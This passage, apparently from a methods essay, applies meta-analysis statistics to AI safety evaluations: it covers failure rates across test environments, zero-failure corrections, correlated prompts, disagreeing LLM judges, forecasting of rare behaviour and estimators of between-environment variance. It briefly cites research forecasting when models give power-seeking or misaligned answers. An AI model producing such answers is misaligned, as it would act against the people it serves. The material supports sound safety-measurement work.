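The standard random-effects calculation treats v as a known constant, but v comes from the same count as y. If the true rate is 0.4%, 1,000 runs could easily produce two failures or seven. Two failures give a log-odds of −6.2 with variance 0.50, and seven give −5.0 with variance 0.14. A weighted average gives less weight to measurements with more variance, so the lucky result of two failures counts less than the unlucky result of seven. Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, warn that this correlation between y and v can cause substantial bias, especially in small samples.

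Taking logarithms causes a second bias, in the opposite direction. An expansion in *Random-Effects Meta-Analysis via Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada and Sugimoto, 2025) implies that for rare events the measured log-odds is too low on average by about 1 divided by twice the expected number of failures. With four expected failures that is 0.12, which makes the odds of failure look about 11% lower than they are. Hanada and Sugimoto prove that adding more studies of the same size does not remove this kind of bias. The confidence interval keeps shrinking around the wrong value, so with enough studies a test will almost certainly reject the true average.

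The formulas don't work when there are no failures. Suppose the evaluator adds a seventh environment and sees 0 failures in 1,000 runs, which would happen 37% of the time if the true failure rate were 0.1%. The estimated log-odds is then minus infinity, and its variance is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a failure and half a success, which gives a log-odds of ln(0.5/1,000.5) = −7.6 with a variance of 2.0.

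A correction of a half has some justification, because it cancels the leading bias term in the same expansion. But the expansion is for large counts, and when the count is zero the result depends mostly on the correction. *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, a meta-analysis of lasting heart weakness in children after a complication of COVID-19, had no events in seven of its ten groups of patients, and compared corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The table applies the same three corrections to the seventh environment. The last column again estimates τ² roughly as the variance of the measured log-odds minus the average v, which gave about 1 for the first six environments.

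| Amount added | Log-odds | Variance v | Rough τ² from all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −7.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | −9.2 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | −11.5 | 100 | below zero |

So the same data can suggest that environments differ enormously or not at all, depending on a number the analyst picked. Even the standard correction gives a poor estimate for the seventh environment, which had no failures in 1,000 runs. The corrected 95% interval extends up to a failure rate of 0.8%, but at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.03%. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 0.37%.

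### Using the counts directly

The binomial-normal model avoids the problem by dropping y and v. It keeps the normal distribution for the true log-odds and describes the counts with the binomial distribution:

xⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), where ln(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = θⱼ

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM. Its likelihood is the probability of the observed counts for given values of μ and τ²:

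L(μ, τ²) = ∏ⱼ ∫ C(nⱼ, xⱼ) p(θ)^xⱼ (1 − p(θ))^(nⱼ − xⱼ) φ(θ; μ, τ²) dθ

Here C(nⱼ, xⱼ) is the number of ways to place xⱼ failures among nⱼ runs, p(θ) converts log-odds to a rate, and φ is the normal density. For each environment, the integral averages the probability of the observed failure count over all possible log-odds, weighting each by how common it is in the population. The integral has no exact formula, so a computer approximates it and searches for the μ and τ² that maximize the product.

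This model can handle a zero count. The seventh environment contributes the factor (1 − p)^1000, which is 0.90 at a failure rate p of 0.01%, 0.37 at 0.1% and 0.00004 at 1%. A high rate is therefore very unlikely under the model, and no one has to guess how low the rate is.

Fitted this way, τ is about 0.9 for the first six environments and about 1.4 for all seven. Adding the seventh environment, which had no failures, lowers the median environment's failure rate from 1.8% to 1.1%, as one would hope. But it also raises the upper end of the range that holds the middle 95% of the fitted population from about 9% to about 14%. The normal distribution is symmetric in log-odds, so widening it to cover one very safe environment also extends it towards dangerous ones. A deployer could reasonably object to the assumption that θ is normally distributed, which the binomial part of the model doesn't change.

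Good evidence supports using the counts for single proportions. Hamza, van Houwelingen and Stijnen (2008), in *The binomial distribution of meta-analysis was preferred to model within-study variability*, found that the exact likelihood always did better than the normal approximation, which was often badly biased. The choice can also change the estimate a lot. Dexter, Sondekoppam and Bayman (2025), in *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity*, reanalysed 74 studies of nerve problems after ultrasound-guided anaesthesia, many of them small and with no events. The original analysis estimated each study's proportion and variance separately before pooling them, and reported a rate of 1.2%. The GLMM gave 0.6% for the median study and 2.2% for the mean, which the original analysis was meant to estimate.

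The case for GLMMs is weaker when there are few studies. Lin and Xu recommend them but caution that the fitting algorithm may not converge with fewer than about ten studies or ten events. Seide, Röver and Friede (2018), in *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies*, simulated meta-analyses of up to ten studies. Most unadjusted intervals were too narrow, and GLMM intervals were generally a little narrower than those from other non-Bayesian methods. Bakbergenuly and Kulinskaya (2018), in *Meta-analysis of binary outcomes via generalized linear mixed models*, tried 880 combinations of settings and concluded that GLMMs are difficult to recommend in practice. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* reports that adding a constant to the zeros can work better than a GLMM when there are few studies.

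These three comparisons are weaker evidence against using the binomial model in safety testing than against using it in medicine. All three involved two groups of patients, which requires a more complicated model than a single failure rate per environment. The first two also used baseline event rates of at least 10%, where zeros are uncommon and the binomial model has less of an advantage. The warning about small K still applies, because modelling the counts correctly doesn't make up for having only six environments, and maximum likelihood tends to underestimate τ² when K is small.

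Hanada and Sugimoto offer a partial fix. The usual likelihood-based 95% confidence interval contains every value of μ for which T, twice the difference between its log-likelihood and the maximum, is at most 3.84. With few environments, T tends to be too large, so the interval leaves out values it should contain. A Bartlett correction divides T by a number above 1 to compensate. The exact correction for a GLMM is hard to calculate, so Hanada and Sugimoto use a simple one from the normal model. When all environments have the same v, this correction equals 1 + 2/K, so with six environments the cut-off for T effectively rises from 3.84 to about 5.1.

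In the simulations, with 5 to 50 studies, the corrected intervals kept 95% coverage throughout. Coverage for the most common conventional method was too low and fell further as studies were added. The typical event rate was 12%, so events weren't rare, but some studies had as few as 15 people, so small counts occurred.

The new method can give very wide intervals. Among seven studies of physical distancing and COVID-19, six had no infections in the group that kept its distance. The conventional estimate of the log odds ratio was −1.8, with an interval from −3.4 to −0.2. The new method gave −5.1, with an interval from −17.7 to −0.004, which ranges from a 50-million-fold reduction in the odds to almost no effect. That interval probably reflects how little can be learned from six zeros, but it is too wide to base a decision on. The correction applies only to the confidence interval for μ, so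 it does not produce a prediction interval for a new environment.

### Runs that share a prompt

The binomial formula assumes that the 1,000 runs are independent. Evaluators more often write perhaps 100 prompts and run each one ten times, and some prompts cause far more failures than others. If all four failures in environment 1 came from one prompt, the evaluator has found one dangerous prompt in a hundred, which is much weaker evidence about the failure rate than four failures from different prompts.

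Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, split the variance accordingly. For m prompts with R runs each, the variance of the measured rate is

(p(1 − p) − s²)/(mR) + s²/m

where s² is the variance of the failure probability between prompts. More runs per prompt shrink the first term but not the second. The ratio s²/(p(1 − p)) is the intraclass correlation, the same ρ as in the earlier formula for the error from pooling. Rearranging the formula shows that the variance is 1 + (R − 1)ρ times what the binomial formula gives. Survey statisticians call this multiplier the design effect.

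The correlation ρ between runs of the same prompt can be large. In the programming tests of Zhou and colleagues, models either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so ρ was high, ranging from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. At their median ρ of 0.74, ten runs per prompt would give a design effect of 7.7. The 1,000 runs would then be equivalent to about 130 independent ones, and v for environment 1 would be 1.9 instead of 0.25. Safety tests may have a very different ρ. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times on four open models, and on the harder benchmarks many prompts had success rates far from both 0 and 1, which lowers ρ. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs per problem is enough to estimate ρ usefully.

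When each environment has its own prompts, understating v makes the estimated τ² too large. The spread of the measured log-odds includes both v and τ², so any part of v that the analyst fails to subtract is counted in τ². If the design effect were 7.7 in all six environments, the rough estimate of τ² would fall from about 1.0 to about 0.4. Ignoring the shared prompts would therefore make the prediction interval too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

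That reasoning fails if the evaluator uses the same prompts in every environment. An unusually easy set of prompts would lower all the measured rates together, so the evaluator could not detect the error from the spread between environments. Using the same automated judge in every environment creates the same problem.

### Judges that disagree

A language model usually judges whether each run is a failure, and different judges give different answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this disagreement on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which also funded the work. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models, eight times with each of five wordings of the judging instructions. About 94% of ratings were "safe", and the disagreements were concentrated in borderline cases.

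Messing then calculated how much each source contributed to the variance of the average safety score:

| Source | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% |
| Responses within a hazard category differ | 20.8% |

The first three rows involve the judge and together make up 73%. Sources not shown in the table contribute less than 5% each. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three judges, but it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

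Adding responses reduces the error in the second row, because disagreements about particular responses partly cancel. It does not reduce the errors in the first or third, so an interval that ignores them becomes more misleading as the data grow. Messing showed this with Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired model answers. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. On AILuminate, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

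If one judge scores every environment, an error in its strictness affects all of them and may not show up in τ² at all. Suppose the judge misses half of all real failures, so that the true counts in the six environments are 8, 16, 24, 40, 80 and 120. The true log-odds would all be 0.70 to 0.76 higher than the measured ones, and the spread between them would hardly change. The evaluator would calculate almost the same τ and interval width as from the true counts, but the interval would be centred on about half the true failure rate. Running more tests or adding more environments would not reveal the mistake.

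False alarms, by contrast, hide some of the true variation between environments. A constant rate of false alarms inflates the measured failure rate by the largest proportion where real failures are rarest, so the safest environments look more like the others. If the judge wrongly flags 3 safe runs in every 1,000, the real counts are about 1, 5, 9, 17, 37 and 57, and their log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 1.03 for the measured values.

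Averaging over several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Messing points out that determining which judge is right requires an outside standard, such as human labels. Collecting enough labels is slow when failures are rare. If the judge missed four failures in environment 1, a person who checked 100 randomly chosen runs from the 996 marked safe would have only about a one in three chance of finding any.

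### Forecasting over more queries

A count of zero also discards information, because a run that nearly failed counts the same as one that was never close. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct testing loses resolution as failures become rarer, even when the prompts resemble real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of one specific harmful answer, so they can measure a very small chance without observing a failure.

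Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the worst queries in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should decrease roughly linearly with that score among the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can forecast the score that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

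For misuse such as requests for chemical weapons instructions, forecasts of the worst-case probability across 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation from ten data points, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave changes in the distribution to future work. In the random-effects model, they forecast what happens as n grows inside one environment, and their calculation does not include τ², the variance between environments. A hospital with other users and tools may have a different line, and the ten worst queries from a test environment can't be used to estimate how different it is.

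One of their experiments comes closer to sampling environments. They had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the instructions given to an assistant before a conversation, for fields such as sales and medicine. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to produce a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one model wrote all the prompts, so the forecast covers more settings of the kind that model would invent, which real deployments may not resemble.

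*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries. Its data contain 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 times, and a random 30% of the 7,725 versions served as the test set. Because the split was random across versions, nearly every unseen query is a rewording of a request that was also in the test set.

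## Estimating the variance between environments

Once each environment has a measured log-odds yⱼ and a within-environment variance vⱼ, the evaluator can estimate τ², the variance of the true log-odds across environments. The true values can't be observed, so every estimator starts from the spread of the measured ones and removes the part due to sampling error. Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) describe 16 ways of doing this in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*. The common ones differ mainly in how much weight they give each environment. For the six invented environments, their estimates of τ² range from 0.71 to 0.97.

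### Cochran's Q and the DerSimonian-Laird estimator

The best-known estimator uses a statistic from a 1954 paper by William Cochran:

Q = Σ wⱼ(yⱼ − ȳ)², where wⱼ = 1/vⱼ and ȳ = Σwⱼyⱼ / Σwⱼ

Each environment's squared distance from the weighted mean ȳ counts in proportion to how precisely the evaluator measured that environment. Here ȳ is −3.37, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.3%.

| Environment | Log-odds | Weight w | Share of weight | Contribution to Q |
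| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5.52 | 4.0 | 3% | 18.33 |
| 2 | −4.82 | 7.9 | 6% | 16.63 |
| 3 | −4.41 | 11.9 | 9% | 12.77 |
| 4 | −3.89 | 19.6 | 14% | 5.28 |
| 5 | −3.18 | 38.4 | 28% | 1.46 |
| 6 | −2.75 | 56.4 | 41% | 21.77 |

The contributions add up to a Q of about 76.2. If all six environments had the same failure rate, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 5 and exceeds 12.8 only 2.5% of the time. A Q of 76 or more would then occur less than once in a trillion tries.

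To get from Q to τ², one needs to know how large Q should be on average for a given τ². The sum can be split into two parts:

Q = Σ wⱼ(yⱼ − μ)² − (Σwⱼ)(ȳ − μ)²

Each yⱼ has variance vⱼ + τ² around the true mean μ. Since wⱼvⱼ = 1, the first part averages K + τ²Σwⱼ. The second part is Σwⱼ times the variance of ȳ, which comes to 1 + τ²Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ. Subtracting gives

E(Q) = (K − 1) + τ²(Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ)

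For the six environments, this is 5 + 100.1τ². Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird proposed in 1986 to set the expected value equal to the observed Q and solve for τ², replacing any negative answer with zero:

τ² = max(0, (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ)) = (76.2 − 5)/100.1 = 0.71

This derivation doesn't require the true log-odds to follow a normal distribution. It does treat the vⱼ as known constants.

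The result is lower than the rough value of 1 used so far because the estimate gives the most weight to a pair of environments with similar values of y. Rewriting Q in terms of pairs shows that, before the correction for sampling error, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate is an average of half the squared gap, (yᵢ − yⱼ)²/2, over all 15 pairs, weighted by wᵢwⱼ. Environments 5 and 6 have the most failures, so their pair gets 31% of the weight, but its half squared gap is only 0.09. Only 3% of the weight goes to the pair at the two extremes, environments 1 and 6, which has a half squared gap of 3.8. The weighted average is 0.76, and subtracting 0.05 for sampling error leaves 0.71.

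In medicine, a study usually gets a large weight because it had many patients. In a safety evaluation with the same number of runs in each environment, an environment's weight depends almost entirely on its number of failures, so this estimator mostly measures the spread among the environments with the most failures. With few environments, the estimate is probably too low in most cases, because the two highest of six values are usually closer together than a random pair.

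### Other ways to weight the environments

The simplest alternative drops the weights. The Hedges estimator, also called the Cochran ANOVA estimator, subtracts the average within-environment variance from the ordinary variance of the measured log-odds:

τ² = max(0, Σ(yⱼ − m)²/(K − 1) − Σvⱼ/K) = 1.07 − 0.09 = 0.97

Here m is the plain average of the yⱼ. This is the rough calculation from the earlier sections. Its weakness is that environment 1, with four failures, counts as much as environment 6, with 60.

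The Paule-Mandel estimator weights each environment by 1/(vⱼ + τ²), the inverse of its total variance around μ. The weights then depend on the quantity to be estimated, so the calculation has to search for it. If τ² is right, each squared deviation divided by its total variance should average about 1, and the sum should average K − 1. The method therefore looks for the τ² at which

Σ (yⱼ − μ̂)²/(vⱼ + τ²) = K − 1

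where μ̂ is the mean calculated with the same weights. At τ² = 0, the left-hand side is Q itself, 76.2. At the DerSimonian-Laird value of 0.71 it is 6.5, still above 5, and it reaches 5 at about 0.95. With that τ², environment 6 gets only 1.24 times the weight of environment 1, instead of 14 times.

The two-step DerSimonian-Laird estimator is a shortcut that gives almost the same answer. It uses 0.71 to recalculate the weights and then solves once more, which also gives 0.95.

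Sidik and Jonkman proposed another two-step method. It starts from a crude variance that ignores sampling error, τ₀² = Σ(yⱼ − m)²/K = 0.89, and then calculates

τ² = Σ (yⱼ − μ̂)²/(1 + vⱼ/τ₀²) / (K − 1)

For this data set the result is 0.95. According to Veroniki and colleagues, repeating the second step until the result stops changing would give the Paule-Mandel estimate. The Sidik-Jonkman method starts above zero and stops early, so its estimate is always positive, even when the measurements vary no more than chance would explain.

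Maximum likelihood starts from the normal model, in which yⱼ has mean μ and variance vⱼ + τ², and looks for the μ and τ² that make the observed values most probable. The solution satisfies

τ² = Σ wⱼ²[(yⱼ − μ̂)² − vⱼ] / Σ wⱼ², now with wⱼ = 1/(vⱼ + τ²)

A program starts with a guess for τ², calculates the weights and the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and stops when the value settles, here at 0.76. This estimate is too low because the six values lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, which is also why dividing by K instead of K − 1 makes an ordinary sample variance too low.

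Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by using only the part of the likelihood that doesn't depend on μ, which in effect means using the differences between environments. The correction adds one term to the iteration:

τ² = Σ wⱼ²[(yⱼ − μ̂)² − vⱼ] / Σ wⱼ² + 1/Σ wⱼ

The extra term equals 0.17 and raises the estimate to 0.93. The REML estimate is close to the Paule-Mandel estimate because both methods use the total variance in their weights. REML squares those weights, which gives precisely measured environments slightly more influence.

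The last column of the table again gives the factor around the median odds that covers 95% of environments, if the estimate is exactly right.

| Estimator | τ² | τ | Factor for the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.71 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.76 | 0.87 | 5.5 |
| REML | 0.93 | 0.97 | 6.6 |
| Sidik-Jonkman | 0.95 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Paule-Mandel | 0.95 | 0.98 | 6.8 |
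| Hedges | 0.97 | 0.99 | 6.9 |

Those differences are modest, but they grow quickly when one environment is poorly measured. The seventh environment from the previous section had no failures, and its log-odds has a variance of 2.0 after the usual correction of a half. Including it raises the DerSimonian-Laird estimate only from 0.71 to 0.79, but raises REML to about 1.3, Paule-Mandel to about 1.7 and Hedges to 2.3. None of these four estimates can be considered correct, since they all depend on the correction. The binomial-normal model gave a τ² of about 2. An evaluator who used DerSimonian-Laird by default would have almost ignored the safest environment in the set.

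Real meta-analyses show similar gaps. Veroniki and colleagues applied the estimators to 11 trials of chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer, whose results varied a lot. Maximum likelihood and DerSimonian-Laird both gave 0.13, REML 0.16, Paule-Mandel 0.19, Sidik-Jonkman 0.21 and Hedges 0.22, which is nearly the same order as in the invented data. The order was different in 18 trials for cervical cancer, whose results varied much less. There, Hedges gave zero, REML 0.020 and Sidik-Jonkman 0.047. The documentation of metafor, a meta-analysis package for the programming language R, has an example in which the Hedges estimate suggests that the studies don't differ and the REML estimate suggests that about a third of the variation is real.

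### When the estimate is zero

If Q is below K − 1, the DerSimonian-Laird formula gives a negative number and the analyst reports zero. The Hedges, Paule-Mandel and likelihood estimators also have a minimum of zero. A negative result means only that the measured values happened to be closer together than sampling error alone would make them on average.

With few environments, the estimate of τ² is often zero even when the true rates differ. Suppose six environments each have about four expected failures, so that v is about 0.25, and τ² is also 0.25. The odds of failure in 95% of environments are then within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If v is the same everywhere, Q behaves like 1 + τ²/v times a chi-squared variable, so its average here is twice what it would be without variation between environments. Q still falls below 5, making the estimate zero, in 22% of evaluations. The estimate is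 zero in 39% of evaluations with three environments and in 4% with 20.

An estimate of zero does not establish that the model behaves the same everywhere, though evaluators could easily read it as that good news. If the six environments gave a Q of exactly 5, the estimate would be zero, but a 95% interval for τ² would extend up to about 1.25, which is more variation than any of the estimators found in the original six environments. An analyst who accepts the zero is again pooling all the runs.

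*Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) notes that the DerSimonian-Laird method and similar methods frequently fail to detect variation among two to four studies, and therefore understate the uncertainty of the average. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data*, which examined this problem in published medical reviews and in simulations, warns that assuming zero variance between studies can bias the analysis. Testing whether τ² differs from zero does not reliably catch this error, because the test based on Q has low power when studies are few or small (*The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery*).

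With known vⱼ, the DerSimonian-Laird estimator is unbiased if analysts keep its negative values, so replacing them with zero makes it too high on average. The estimate can still be zero in many evaluations where the true variance is positive.

Some estimators can never give zero. Sidik-Jonkman is one, and another replaces a DerSimonian-Laird estimate of zero with 0.01. They avoid the false reassurance of a zero estimate, but a positive value from them is not evidence of variation. In 14 trials of chemotherapy for sarcoma that showed no variation beyond chance, Veroniki and colleagues got zero from all the common estimators except Sidik-Jonkman, which gave 0.069. Outside knowledge about how much environments tend to differ is a better reason for ruling out zero, and an analyst can include it as a prior distribution for τ.

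### What I² measures

Many meta-analyses report I² instead of τ². It is the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from real differences:

I² = τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s² is a typical within-environment variance. The usual choice is (K − 1)/(Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ), with the original weights 1/vⱼ, which is 0.050 for the six environments. With the DerSimonian-Laird τ², the formula simplifies to (Q − (K − 1))/Q, which gives 93%. With the REML estimate it gives 95%.

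An I² of 95% depends as much on the number of runs per environment as on how much the environments differ. If τ² stays at 0.93, so that the environments differ by the same amount, 100 runs per environment give an s² of about 0.5 and an I² of 65%, while 10,000 runs give an s² of about 0.005 and an I² of 99.5%.

A large evaluation can therefore produce a high I² from trivial differences. If τ were 0.07, almost all environments would have odds of failure within 15% of the median, which is too small a difference to matter to a deployer. With 100,000 runs in each environment, I² would still be about 91%. Conversely, a small evaluation may have an I² of only 30% even when the differences between environments matter a great deal.

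I² also changes slowly near the top of its range. Hönekopp and Linden (2022), in *Heterogeneity estimates in a biased world*, simulated psychology experiments with a median of 100 participants. Raising τ by a third, from 0.33 to 0.44, increased the average I² only from 78% to 86%. With no true variation, I² still averaged 7%, because negative estimates were set to zero.

τ is more useful than I² in a safety report because it converts directly into a factor for the odds. I² is useful for budgeting test runs, since a value of 95% means extra runs in the same environments would add little.

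### An interval for τ²

The Paule-Mandel equation also leads to a confidence interval, called the Q-profile interval. If τ² is the true value, the sum

Σ (yⱼ − μ̂)²/(vⱼ + τ²)

follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With five degrees of freedom, it falls between 0.83 and 12.83 in 95% of repetitions. The interval contains every τ² for which the sum calculated from the data lies between those limits. The sum decreases as τ² increases, so the evaluator only needs to find the two values at which it crosses them.

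For the six environments, the sum equals 12.83 at τ² = 0.31 and 0.83 at τ² = 6.3. The 95% interval for τ² is therefore 0.31 to 6.3, which gives an interval for τ of 0.56 to 2.5. If τ is 0.56, 95% of environments have odds of failure within a factor of 3 of the median, and this factor rises to about 140 if τ is 2.5.

The choice of estimator matters little compared with that range. Switching from DerSimonian-Laird to Hedges changes the factor from 5.2 to 6.9. More runs wouldn't help much either, since ten times as many with the same failure rates would still give an interval of roughly 0.4 to 6.4. The uncertainty comes from having only six environments. With 20 environments and a similar spread, the interval would be roughly 0.5 to 2.2.

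The interval is lopsided because six draws from a widely spread population can easily land close together, while six draws from a narrow one rarely land far apart. The textbook method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors produces a symmetric interval instead. Applied to the maximum-likelihood estimate, it gives −0.19 to 1.70. This range includes zero, which the Q statistic decisively rules out, and excludes most of the large values consistent with the data. Veroniki and colleagues report that such intervals work well only when there are many studies. They also warn against intervals from resampling the studies, which were the narrowest in their examples and had coverage far from 95% in simulations.

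The Q-profile interval is exact for any number of environments, but only if the vⱼ are known and both the measurements and the true log-odds are normally distributed. Van Aert, Van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q-statistic*, found that intervals of this type can contain the true τ² too rarely under realistic conditions, especially when the individual studies are small. They attributed this to estimated variances and to measurements that are not normally distributed. Both problems apply to environment 1, which had four failures, so the range of 0.31 to 6.3, though already wide, may be too narrow.

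The interval can also be empty. If the measured values are so close together that Q is below 0.83, no τ² satisfies the condition. This probably means that chance produced an unusually tight cluster or that the vⱼ are too large, so an empty interval does not establish that τ² is zero.

### How the estimators compare in simulations

In a simulation, the researcher sets τ², generates many artificial meta-analyses, and checks how close each estimator comes to the true value. The largest comparison is by Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*. They tested nine estimators on 5,440 combinations of settings, with 2 to 100 studies per meta-analysis, and generated 5,000 meta-analyses for each combination. Most combinations had a yes-or-no outcome, measured as a log odds ratio between two groups of patients.

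DerSimonian-Laird estimates were too low when studies were small and the true variation was large, more so for yes-or-no outcomes than for continuous ones. Langan and colleagues suggest this is because the method's weights depend only on the estimated within-study variances. In some settings with little true variation, Sidik-Jonkman estimates averaged more than twice the true value, while those from almost all the other methods were about right.

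The Paule-Mandel estimator did well except when the studies differed greatly in size. When half the studies had 40 participants and the other half had 2,000 to 4,000, its estimates were clearly too high, probably because it gives small studies a relatively large weight. The Hedges estimator gives them even more weight, and its estimates were also much too high. REML and the two-step DerSimonian-Laird estimator had smaller errors in these mixed sets, and their estimates were less often too low than those of plain DerSimonian-Laird.

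A safety evaluation can resemble the mixed sets even if every environment gets the same number of runs. In the example, the within-environment variances differ by a factor of 14, less than in those simulations. Adding the environment with no failures raises the factor to more than 100, and in that case Paule-Mandel and Hedges did give much higher values than REML.

When the average event probability was 5% or 1%, all nine estimators considerably underestimated the variance unless the studies were large. Even at 1%, the largest studies had 10 to 20 events in each group, so the number of events probably matters more than the rate. An evaluator can therefore avoid this underestimate by adding runs where failures are scarce or by using the binomial-normal model.

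The true log-odds may also not be normally distributed. Blázquez-Rincón, Sánchez-Meca and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity estimation in meta-analysis of standardized mean differences*, tested 45 estimators on symmetric and skewed distributions of true effects, with 1,000 meta-analyses in each of 1,350 conditions. Skewness in either direction made most estimates lower and more variable, but it hardly changed which estimators were the most or least biased. Methods derived without assuming normality were not reliably more robust than likelihood methods that do assume it. For most estimators, estimates varied about as much in the most skewed cases with 30 studies as in normal cases with 10.

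They also found a trade-off between bias and variance. The Hedges estimator was nearly unbiased in every condition but was among the most variable, with about twice the variance of the least variable estimators when the effects were normally distributed and about four times when they were most skewed. The smallest meta-analyses they examined had ten studies, so the trade-off could be worse with six.

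Reanalyses of two real reviews of psychological treatments show how much skewness can matter. In a review with 33 roughly normally distributed estimates, τ² ranged from 0.11 to 0.39 depending on the method used to estimate it. In a review with 30 strongly skewed estimates, it ranged from almost zero to 1.18, even though the average over methods was similar in the two reviews.

Selective reporting is a different threat. Hönekopp and Linden simulated 1,440 kinds of research literature, including some in which researchers kept reanalysing their data until they found an effect and journals rejected up to 80% of the non-significant results. They compared five estimators on sets of 9 to 72 studies. REML did well with both honest and biased reporting. Paule-Mandel did almost as well as REML when reporting was honest but poorly when it was biased, while DerSimonian-Laird still did well with biased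 reporting.

That result applies only loosely to AI. A developer who drops environments where its model does badly selects on the failure rate, not on statistical significance, and removing the highest failure rates usually makes the remaining ones look more alike. No estimator can recover the environments that the developer left out.

These simulations all compared two groups, whereas here each environment has a single failure rate. The difference may matter, because Bakbergenuly, Hoaglin and Kulinskaya (2020) report in *Estimation in meta-analyses of response ratios* that the performance of these methods varies widely with the kind of effect measured. For ratios of two averages, they found the estimates of τ² considerably biased or unreliable, and intervals for τ² seldom reached 95% coverage with fewer than 40 observations per study.

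### Which estimator to use

Experts disagree about which estimator to use. In 2015, Veroniki and colleagues recommended Paule-Mandel in general and REML as another good choice for continuous outcomes. Three years later, Langan and colleagues recommended REML, although six of the eight authors had also worked on the earlier review. They explain that earlier recommendations relied on simulations that did not include studies of very different sizes, where Paule-Mandel performs badly.

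Some of the earlier disagreement may also have come from researchers promoting their own methods. Langan and colleagues found 12 simulation studies in a previous review, and in eight of them the researchers recommended an estimator they had just proposed. For example, the original Sidik-Jonkman method looked good in its developers' simulations because those included only cases with a lot of true variation.

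Official practice is also split. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, now uses REML as the default in its software. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of its handbook by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), describes DerSimonian-Laird as the simplest version and says that others have better statistical properties. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses Paule-Mandel when there are at least five studies, according to *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis* (2026). *A comparison of 20 heterogeneity variance estimators in statistical synthesis* differs from both, preferring two modified forms of DerSimonian-Laird to Paule-Mandel.

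Jackson, Veroniki and colleagues (2017), in *Paule‐Mandel estimators for network meta‐analysis with random inconsistency effects*, point out that the Paule-Mandel estimator doesn't assume a normal distribution and that users don't have to check whether the calculation converged. They still call REML the gold standard, and they doubt that avoiding the normal assumption helps much, because likelihood methods have performed well with other distributions.

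REML is the more defensible default for safety tests. When failures are rare, within-environment variances will often differ greatly, which tends to make Paule-Mandel and Hedges overestimate τ². Maximum likelihood is a poor choice even though it often has the smallest mean squared error. Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but a deployer who underestimates τ² will expect a new environment to be safer than it may be. If any environment has only a handful of failures, a binomial-normal fit is a useful check on all of these methods.

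No estimator is dependable with six environments. Langan and colleagues found that all estimators were imprecise with fewer than ten studies and often missed large variation, and they advise against treating any single estimate as reliable. Veroniki and colleagues suggest trying several estimators when studies are few. An evaluator who does this should name the main estimator before the first run. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick the lowest estimate afterwards, which gives the most reassuring prediction. With the seventh environment included, the evaluator could choose any τ² from 0.79 to 2.3.

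## Calculating a prediction interval for a new environment

A prediction interval combines the estimates of μ and τ² into a range for the failure rate of one new environment. The usual formula is the one that Higgins and colleagues proposed in 2009. On the log-odds scale, the interval is

μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE²)

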